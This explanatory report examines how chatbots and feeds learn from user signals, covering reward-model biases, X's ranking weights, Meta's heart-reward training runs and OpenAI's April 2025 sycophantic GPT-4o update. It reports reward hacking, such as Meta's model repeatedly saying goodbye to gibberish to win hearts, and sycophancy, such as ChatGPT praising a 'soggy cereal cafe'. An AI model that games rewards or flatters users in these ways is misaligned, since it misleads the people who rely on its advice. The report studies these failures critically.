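One problem was delayed feedback. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer later, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers higher than questions. In the bakery conversation, the most useful first reply might be to ask how many months of savings the user has, but a model with this bias would give that question a low score.

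Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues link this bias to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Similarly, messages that included "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

The other two biases are forms of the context problem. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the label by identifying the use, without judging the reply. Models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, so they rated a reply too highly when the user was already delighted.

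These errors matter more in reinforcement learning than in choosing among a few samples. A selector can pick only from what the chatbot already writes, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the chatbot as it changes and can move it far toward whatever the scorer overrates. For this reason, and because version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues used the two models only to help rank candidates for the training set.

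Correcting a reward model doesn't always correct the chatbot trained with it. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the rise to the chatbot imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and they now clean up the training prompts as well.

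### Reward models on newer conversations

A reward model can also do badly simply because the conversations have changed. Nie and colleagues took a preference model trained on data up to September 23, 2024, and tested it on that batch and three later ones. Annotators compared replies in existing conversations for part of the data, and for the rest they chatted with the characters and compared replies as they went.

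| Batch of annotations | Accuracy, existing conversations | Accuracy, annotators' own chats |
|---|---|---|
| September 23 (latest in training) | 0.725 | 0.608 |
| October 18 | 0.572 | 0.503 |
| November 18 | 0.558 | 0.500 |
| December 29 | 0.575 | 0.513 |

On the later batches of annotators' own chats, the model did little better than guessing, which would give 0.5. Almost all of the drop in accuracy appeared at the first new batch, less than a month later, and accuracy then stayed roughly level. The model therefore seems to have learned a good deal that was specific to its training batches, rather than gradually going out of date. Nie and colleagues likewise conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

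Retraining with each new batch raised accuracy on existing conversations from that batch to between 0.72 and 0.74, with little or no loss on older ones. But Meta had to collect new comparisons from annotators first, whereas a feed gets new labels from ordinary use.

Some of the trouble may come from noisy test labels. They hid a real improvement in a separate experiment, where three annotators judged each pair of replies. Measured against one randomly chosen judgment per pair, accuracy stayed between 59% and 60% during training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 67% to about 71%.

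### What users write next

People who comment on posts in a feed are usually talking to the author or to each other. In a chat, users reply to the system that wrote the message, and they often explain what was wrong with it. They also send follow-up messages far more often than they click a heart.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% repeated an earlier request with added feedback or clarification, and 4.8% repeated one with nothing new. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so a company that relied on praise alone would miss most of what users reveal.

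The researchers, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, turned the renewed attempts into training data. When a user asked for more statistics, for example, a model rewrote its earlier reply to include them. The rewrite then served as the preferred reply to the user's original message, and the earlier reply as the rejected one. They trained the assistant on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which computes the Bradley-Terry loss from the assistant's own probabilities for the two replies and so needs no separate reward model. They also gave the assistant a short profile of each user, drawn from past conversations.

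In tests on WildChat messages, with another AI model as judge, the trained assistant's replies beat the original ChatGPT replies 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. A version trained on rewrites made without the user's follow-up reached 46.3%, so most of the gain came from training on users' requests, and the follow-ups added about six points.

Quality filtering made an even bigger difference. Without it, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The researchers discarded rewrites that an existing reward model scored below the original reply, along with other low-quality examples. That model therefore largely determined which of the users' corrections the assistant learned from.

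*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had already found such messages hard to use. In WildChat and a second collection of chats, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples the researchers read, users praised the model for going along with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to do more. An assistant trained to repeat whatever users praised would learn from those cases too.

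The researchers also tested whether the content of complaints helps. A stronger model answered the original requests again, either from scratch or with the complaint in view, and they trained small models on its answers. For one model, Vicuna-7B, using the complaints from WildChat raised the score on a benchmark of 80 short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 28.0 to 23.4. One explanation they offer is that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

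Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the tests are at fault. They made four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error, such as a reversal of cause and effect. They then asked models to improve these 2,000 versions with or without a simulated user's correction. The correction raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. In the cases where the large model fixed the error only with the correction, a strong AI judge comparing the fixed and unfixed versions picked the fixed one just 54.6% of the time. The judge tended to miss the same errors that the model had missed, and to reward changes of style.

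That is good evidence against trusting such judges, and it casts some doubt on earlier negative results. The evidence that real feedback helps is weaker. On real conversations, the large model addressed the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it had seen the complaint and in 70% when it hadn't. But a model that has seen a complaint will naturally address it more often, even if the complaint is wrong. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these cases. The models in this study also revised single answers, without further training.

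The same study found that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then mention that she is vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, but a company that trains on her message as a correction could end up with an assistant that gives everyone vegan recipes.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewrite and the reward model. Their method takes the reply $y$ that the assistant gave to a conversation $x$, adds the user's next message $o$ to the input, and recomputes how probable each token of the old reply would have been. The training signal for token $i$ is

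$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token. If a complaint cuts the probability of a word from 20% to 5%, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely next time, when no one has complained yet. If the user simply changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing.

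The researchers trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. Most models improved only modestly. Qwen3-8B, for instance, went from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark that compares replies with those of a reference model. Personalization worked faster. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time.

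The speed is also a risk. If the bakery owner objects that the assessment was too harsh, the model assigns the critical sentences a lower probability in hindsight, and training then makes it less likely to write them in the first place. Nothing in the method checks whether the assessment was correct. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback, and that users might reward misleading replies. They suggest that the hindsight prompt include principles for interpreting what users say. Because the assistant itself is the only scorer, there is no separate reward model that an auditor could check for a bias toward flattery.

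Follow-up messages also miss the many dissatisfied users who just leave. Feeds learn about users who give no feedback by recording how long they linger on a post, and researchers have tried something similar for chat. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking as they read replies to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Few people would want an assistant to watch them through a webcam, but websites can easily record mouse movements.

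Users can also be polite about a reply that didn't help. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from feedback while in use, proposes that future systems predict what users will do, such as buying, editing, returning an item or canceling a booking. In such data, someone who says thanks and gives up appears as a person who bought nothing, and a returned item can reveal a problem the user couldn't have seen during the conversation. The proposal is untested over long periods, and behavioral data has its own biases. The approach also suits shops and booking services better than general assistants, which rarely receive data on what happened afterward. The bakery owner may learn only after a year whether the advice was good, and her assistant will have no record of the result unless she returns to report it.

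## Combining several objectives into one score

A company that can predict hearts, replies and return visits still has to decide how much each should count. X does this for its feed by setting weights $w_k$, which multiply the predicted probabilities $p_k$ in the score $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$. TikTok's feed seems to work similarly. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes a reported formula that adds up predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time, each multiplied by what appears to be the value the company puts on it. Developers of assistants face a similar decision when they train a model on several rewards, and Meta has published an experiment in which it varied one of the weights.

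### X's weights

Twitter published its weights in 2023, and X published new ones on August 13, 2026. A dash means the published list has no separate weight for that reaction.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
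| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback short of a report) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The positive weights for 2023 come from Social Media Today, and the negative ones come from Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works*. The August column comes from Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Social Media Today's coverage of the August release reports the same positive values, and Li and Gao also put the new reply weight at 5.0.

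Suppose a viewer's candidate posts include a joke and a question about local schools. She has a 1% chance of replying to the question, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 5% chance of liking it. For the joke, the chances are 0.2%, 6% and 25%.

| Contribution to the score | Question, 2023 | Joke, 2023 | Question, 2026 | Joke, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Repost | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
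| Like | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.180 | 0.212 | 0.095 | 0.195 |

The joke scores 18% higher than the question with the 2023 weights and more than twice as high with the August weights, even though she is five times as likely to reply to the question.

The question would outscore the joke if the reply weight were above 17.5. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. If both posts met those conditions, the question would score 0.245 and the joke 0.225. But if the chance of a like on the joke rose from 25% to 30%, the joke would score higher again.

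Each weight multiplies the probability that a given viewer will react, not the number of people who already have. The weights therefore don't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim that spread widely after the August release and that X corrected the next day in a note added to the code. According to Antipov's account of the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the chance of a like is 5% and the chance of a report is a thousandth of that, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

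A weight therefore combines the value X places on a reaction with a correction for how rare the reaction is. The weight of 20 for copying a link doesn't mean X values it 40 times as much as a like. To find out how much a reaction matters in practice, an outsider would also need to know how likely it usually is.

The reactions that count toward the score have changed too. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute was glad that the formula seemed to leave out whether a viewer would pause on a post, because ranking by involuntary reactions would promote posts that people can't help staring at. The August formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second the model predicts the viewer will spend on it. Taken at face value, 125 predicted seconds would add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

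### When likes can replace replies

In the example, a few more likes can always make up for missing replies. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They sort reactions into fast ones, such as likes and reposts, which take one click, and slow ones, such as replies and quotes, which require reading and writing. A scoring rule is fungible if a fast reaction can replace a slow one at the same rate whatever the predictions are. In a weighted sum, that rate is the ratio of the weights. Making up for one percentage point of reply probability took 27 points of like probability with the 2023 weights and takes ten with the August weights.

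Li and Gao prove that any fungible rule ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Changing the weights alters the rate of exchange, but likes can still replace replies. To prevent that, a company has to change the form of the rule. The version they recommend multiplies the score by a gate:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{S_{\text{slow}} - \theta}{c}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, $\theta$ is a threshold, $c$ sets how sharply the gate closes, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. With the 2023 weights, $S_{\text{slow}}$ is 0.135 for the question and 0.027 for the joke. For illustration, take $\theta = 0.08$ and $c = 0.02$. The gate multiplies the question's score by 0.94 and the joke's by 0.07, giving final scores of 0.169 and 0.014. Even if the viewer were certain to like the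 joke, it would score only about 0.039.

### What the simulation found

The gate could affect misinformation if unreliable sources attract mostly fast reactions. Li and Gao looked for this pattern in 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They could classify about 2% of the posts, based on the websites those posts linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies averaged 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts, compared with 46% for high-credibility posts.

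They then built a small version of X's 2023 ranker, which predicts four reactions from 18 facts about the post, its author and the time of day. The simulation gave each post exposure in proportion to its score and drew reactions at random according to the predictions. Only the scoring rule changed between comparisons, so any difference in exposure came from the rule. The main test used 2,500 posts of each kind and 100 runs per rule.

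The table shows how much exposure other changes shifted away from low-credibility posts, as a share of what the threshold gate achieved.

| Change to the 2023 scoring rule | Effect relative to the gate |
|---|---|
| Threshold gate on replies and quotes | 100% |
| Best of 2,083 sets of weights (quotes only) | 74.6% |
| Best set that keeps the ranking close to the original | 24.3% |
| Likes and reposts set to zero | 6.9% |
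| X's 2026 reply and quote weights | No significant change |

About three-quarters of the 2,083 sets shifted exposure toward low-credibility posts. Li and Gao conclude that X can't fix the problem by adjusting weights but could add the gate without losing engagement.

The study is less conclusive than that. In a large sample of the classified posts, low-credibility posts received about a third as many views on average as high-credibility posts, and the simulation gave them a similar share. The change Li and Gao call narrowing the credibility gap therefore takes exposure from posts that already had less of it. That may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why misinformation would spread faster.

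Setting likes and reposts to zero achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect, which is also puzzling. If the problem is that likes stand in for replies, ignoring likes should remove most of it. As a check, the researchers built a gate of the same shape that depended on likes and reposts instead. It moved different posts down and shifted less exposure than the original gate, but it still had about two-thirds of the original's effect, calculated by subtracting the reported difference from the main result.

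The way the simulation assigns exposure may explain both results. Exposure is proportional to the score, so a rule can shift exposure by spreading the scores out, even if the order of posts stays the same. If X squared every score, for example, a post with twice the median score would get four times the median exposure instead of twice. Gates spread scores out in a similar way, and high-credibility posts tend to start with higher scores. The proof about weighted sums doesn't cover this effect because it concerns only the order of posts.

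In a real feed, the order of posts matters most. In the simulation, the top 10% of posts were the same with and without the gate, and at least 98% of the top 20% were the same. Li and Gao cite this as a reason to expect no loss of engagement. However, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X selects about 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35. If the gate left the top of each viewer's ranking equally unchanged, viewers would hardly notice the gate. Individual feeds might change more, because X's ranker takes the viewer into account and the simulated ranker does not. Li and Gao call for a test on a real platform.

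The gate also did not specifically demote false claims. A language model rated the claims in 400 of the posts, and the gate moved the posts it rated misleading down slightly less than the rest. Posts with critical Community Notes, the fact-checks that X's users write, relied less on fast reactions than similar posts without notes. Li and Gao therefore don't present the gate as a misinformation detector. They got better results on misleading claims by adding a text classifier with a small weight, but had only those 400 posts to train and test it on.

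### Meta's three training runs

Meta ran a comparable experiment on an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on three rewards. One reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness, another scored safety, and the third, described earlier, predicted hearts. Meta kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and set the heart weight to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The training used rejection sampling with four replies per prompt and the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

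They then assigned users at random to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

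Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19%. It is probably too narrow because the researchers treated every prompt as independent, even though one person may send dozens.

The paper puts the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages don't mean much, because only differences between reward-model scores carry information. If the scores are on the usual scale for models trained on comparisons, a difference of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time, and a difference of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52% of the time. The paper's introduction says training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, which describes the results more favorably than the table supports.

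It's also unclear why helpfulness fell. The researchers found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, while hearts and safety conflicted. They attribute the trade-off to the fixed amount of training in each run, which meant that a larger share for hearts left less for everything else. Some of the loss may therefore come from less training on helpfulness, and some from a real conflict between the two goals. A fourth run that gave the same share to an unrelated reward would have helped to separate these causes.

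The assistant's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight wished them well and said goodbye, then did so again after every further message.

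This is reward hacking, but it explains little of the 28% increase in hearts. Replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the 2.1 percentage points of additional goodbyes would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. "Bye" was a convenient warning sign because the researchers could count it. An assistant that had become slightly too encouraging about people's business plans would be harder to catch, and the paper reports no test for that.

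Meta's method only loosely matches X's weighted sum. X adds up the predictions for each post. Meta trained each objective on its own set of prompts, so the safety model scored replies to adversarial prompts and the heart model scored replies to ordinary user messages. No reply received a combined score of 0.7 times helpfulness plus 0.3 times safety plus 0.3 times hearts. The weights determined how strongly each set of prompts influenced the shared model. In X's feed, likes make up for missing replies within a post's score, whereas in Meta's runs, the warmth the model learned in some conversations could carry over to others.

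### Sums, constraints and gates

The Meta researchers limited the damage by trying several weights and favoring the moderate version. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts on a reply only when that reply's helpfulness score is high.

Take two answers to the user who wants to quit her job and open a bakery, with the helpfulness score $H$ and the heart score $L$ converted to a common scale. A frank answer has $H = 1.0$ and $L = 0$. A cheerful one that skips the risks has $H = 0.4$ and $L = 1.6$. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the cheerful answer wins by 0.76 to 0.70. Now suppose hearts count only if helpfulness is at least 0.8:

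$$R = 0.7\,H + 0.3\,L \cdot \mathbf{1}[H \ge 0.8]$$

The cheerful answer's score drops to 0.28, and no number of hearts can make up for that. A cheerful answer that also explained the risks could still earn the full reward. The researchers expect such a rule to allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but discourage one after a greeting, though they haven't tested it.

Alternatively, a developer can set a constraint on the whole model, such as maximizing hearts while keeping average helpfulness at or above a level $h$. A common way to do this is to maximize

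$$L + \lambda\,(H - h)$$

and to raise $\lambda$ whenever average helpfulness is below $h$ and lower it when there is room to spare. At any moment this is still a weighted sum. The difference is that the developer chooses the level of helpfulness, and the training procedure finds the weight needed to maintain it. Someone still has to pick the level. If Meta had required the original score of 1.53, neither version trained on hearts would have qualified, while a minimum of 1.4 would have let the moderate one through.

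A constraint on average helpfulness lets a model sacrifice any helpfulness above the minimum to get more hearts, so training tends to push the average down to the limit. It also lets good replies in one kind of conversation offset bad ones in another. A model could meet the standard with excellent answers about code while flattering everyone who asks about a bakery. Gates on individual replies prevent this, provided that the helpfulness score is right. The score is often wrong about flattery, as Shapira and colleagues found with public reward models. A flattering answer that the helpfulness model overrates would pass the gate and still be rewarded for its hearts.

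*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* cites *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *The Perfect Blend* (2024), which both split alignment into separate rewards and train under constraints. Meta used a variant of the framework from *The Perfect Blend* for its three runs, but combined the objectives by simple mixing.

X's feed also has rules beyond the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes code that squeezes a post's score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post, if its predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones. The December release seems to add a way to leave individual terms out of the sum. According to Mick, X labels posts that push people to reply and states in the label's description that the ranking won't count predicted replies to them. Similar labels cover shares and clicks. The final switch for this rule isn't in the public code, so outsiders can't confirm that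 the rule is active.

This rule and the one Li and Gao propose treat replies in opposite ways. Their gate uses predicted replies as evidence of thought, and they argue that it would be hard to manipulate because replies take effort to write. X apparently found that authors write posts to attract replies, and it also labels suspected AI-written replies as "slop". Once a gate depends on a signal, people have a reason to produce it, and language models have made replies easy to write.

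### Who sets the weights

Companies set the weights of their feeds and can change them at any time. Mick traces X's weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72 in December. The first two changes increased its magnitude by exactly 10%, and the last by about 5%. This looks more like manual adjustment than the output of a calculation, though the code doesn't record why people chose those values. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero after internal research linked it to low-quality and toxic posts.

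Users can affect the predictions but not the weights. Someone who often marks posts as "not interested" helps the system predict which posts she will reject, while X decides how much her rejection counts. Companies can also change which judgments enter the score. According to Meta's *Ranking and Content*, the company surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses their answers to predict which other posts they will find worthwhile.

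Outsiders can examine the weights only if a company publishes them. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that an earlier release of X's code appeared to leave them out, making it hard to tell why certain posts ranked highest. Publishing the weights would reveal less about an assistant, because someone who knows that Meta used a heart weight of 0.3 still can't calculate how the model will answer a given question. Changing the weight also means training the model again, which took Meta one to two days on 256 processors. When OpenAI added a reward based on user feedback to GPT-4o in 2025, outsiders had to judge the result from the model's replies.

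The weight in an assistant also determines whose preferences count. The helpfulness model learned from annotators who followed Meta's guidelines, and the heart model learned from the small group of users who press hearts. Raising the heart weight gives that group more influence over how the assistant talks to everyone. X's feed also uses the same weights for everyone, but it multiplies them by predictions about the individual viewer, so someone who never likes jokes will see few jokes. In Meta's experiment, the user with the bakery plan would get the warmer tone whether or not she had ever pressed a heart.

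## A/B tests and the choice of which model to release

Meta trained three versions of its assistant with different weights on heart reactions and compared them on live users. A company that does this regularly is running an optimizer. Engineers build several variants, the company picks a winner based on users' behavior, and the next variants start from that winner. Over time this pushes the assistant toward whatever the tests measure, even if the training data contains no user signals.

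A company can use an A/B test to choose which model to release without knowing why users prefer it. In August 2024, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, after experiments showed that users tended to prefer the new version. In release notes that Digital Trends quoted, the company wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the replies had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

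### How a weak correlation adds up

Suppose a team builds eight variants of an assistant, tests them all and releases the one whose users return most often. If the variants' return rates follow a normal distribution, the highest of the eight will average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose also that variants that flatter more tend to have higher return rates, with a correlation of 0.3. This is a weak link, since flattery would account for only 9% of the variation in return rates. If both traits are normally distributed and related in a straight line, a variant that is $r$ standard deviations above average in return rate will on average be $0.3r$ above average in flattery. With $\rho$ for the correlation and $m_N$ for the expected best of $N$ variants, each release raises flattery by

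$$\Delta F = \rho\, m_N = 0.3 \times 1.42 \approx 0.43$$

standard deviations. Eight releases raise it by 3.4. The average variant would then be more flattering than all but about one in 3,000 of the variants the team started with, although nobody on the team wanted flattery or measured it.

| Variants tested per release | Winner's return rate | Rise in flattery per release | Rise over eight releases |
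|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 4.2 |

All figures are in standard deviations. Doubling the number of variants from eight to 16 makes the rise only about 25% larger, while doubling the number of releases doubles it.

Choosing which model to release by A/B test follows the same arithmetic as best-of-N, except that the team selects among whole models instead of replies. Unlike in best-of-N, the team then builds new variants based on each winner, so the assistant can end up far outside its original range.

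The result assumes that the correlation holds as flattery increases, that each round offers as much variation as the last, and that the gains persist. The correlation might not hold, because users may tolerate some praise but find a lot of it ridiculous. If only half of the accumulated flattery carried over into each new round, the total would level off at about 0.85 standard deviations. Noise in the tests also slows the increase. If random error varied as much as the true return rates, flattery would rise by 2.4 standard deviations over eight releases instead of 3.4.

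Selection can also work in users' favor. If accuracy correlated with return rate as strongly as flattery does, it would rise just as fast. But a test that measures only return rates can't show which of the two has been rising.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta's work on its AI characters is the most fully documented case of this kind of selection. Nie and colleagues state that the goal was to improve engagement through repeated updates. Meta built 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025. It developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024, relying mostly on annotators' comparisons, and tested the other eight on the public.

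In a typical test, Meta gives the new version to a random 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, then compares the two groups over seven days. It uses two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i$$

where $n$ is the number of users in the group and $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods, such as days, in which user $i$ was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all:

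$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the user's total activity during the week, such as messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if there was any activity and 0 otherwise.

Depth is misleading by itself. Suppose half the users in a group send 20 messages a week and the other half send two, so depth is 11. If a new version drives away all the light users, depth rises to 20, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall, so the company needs both measures.

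| Version and release date | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
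| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight public releases improved both breadth and depth, not seven as the paper's headline claims. Breadth fell for version 8 and depth fell for version 12, so each measure improved in seven releases. On each measure, five of those seven improvements were statistically significant by the usual standard.

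If every gain had persisted, the eight changes would have compounded to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. Those totals are probably too high, because a seven-day test can't distinguish a lasting change from curiosity about something new. Also, if version 12 was still in production when Meta tested version 13, part of version 13's gain only recovered what version 12 had lost, and its improvement over version 11 was about 16%.

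The versions also differed in their use of images. Version 9 let users ask for images in the chat, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, and version 10 sent images without being asked. Meta used the same kind of test to choose its training methods. For example, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from older versions.

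Meta pushed reinforcement learning too hard on version 12, the one clear failure. Because of that failure, Meta set a 65% ceiling on the reward model's win rate, and the team now considers 60% ideal.

Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling and that their success confirms the rule. But according to their appendix, version 14 exceeded the ceiling, with a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, and had the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11, with 66.5%, had also done very well. The gap between win rates on user traffic and internal traffic was a better warning sign. Version 12 was the only release to score high on user traffic and well below 50% on internal traffic, which suggests that it had learned quirks of one reward model's data. One failure is still too little evidence for setting a threshold on either measure.

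The team also tracks traits of the replies across versions. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share without a preachy tone rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. Nie and colleagues count both as improvements, and many users probably agreed. But a character that had begun to flatter users would also score as more positive and less preachy. The published list of traits includes emojis, refusals and walls of text, but no measure of flattery.

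### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of how it released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds reporting from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, teams tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

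Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests can't rule out such a combined effect, because each shows only what one change does while everything else stays the same.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers created many versions of the update, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

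OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures in its A/B tests. It had also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well on such a test for that reason alone, so the good result was weak evidence that the replies had become more helpful.

Before a release, OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with the model, which it calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers gave the favorable numbers more weight than a few people's impressions and released HH. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

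The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If it did reach the review, giving the testers more authority would have helped more than better detection.

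The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Someone seriously planning a bakery would have had less reason to doubt such an answer. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

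That version, GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". But GG was better at math, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI kept it to preserve those gains. In the worked example, undoing the last of eight releases would likewise leave 3.0 of the 3.4 standard deviations in place.

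Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporting doesn't establish how much flattery contributed. OpenAI withdrew HH only a few days after releasing it to everyone, so the versions it kept running for months matter more here.

In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the incident, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer post it promised to:

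- treat problems of behavior, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- add evaluations for sycophancy and improve its A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

### What companies say they test for now

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to useful things.

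That reasoning is incomplete, because HH also raised the daily return rate. A count of return visits includes people who come back because the assistant solves their problems and some who come back because it praises them.

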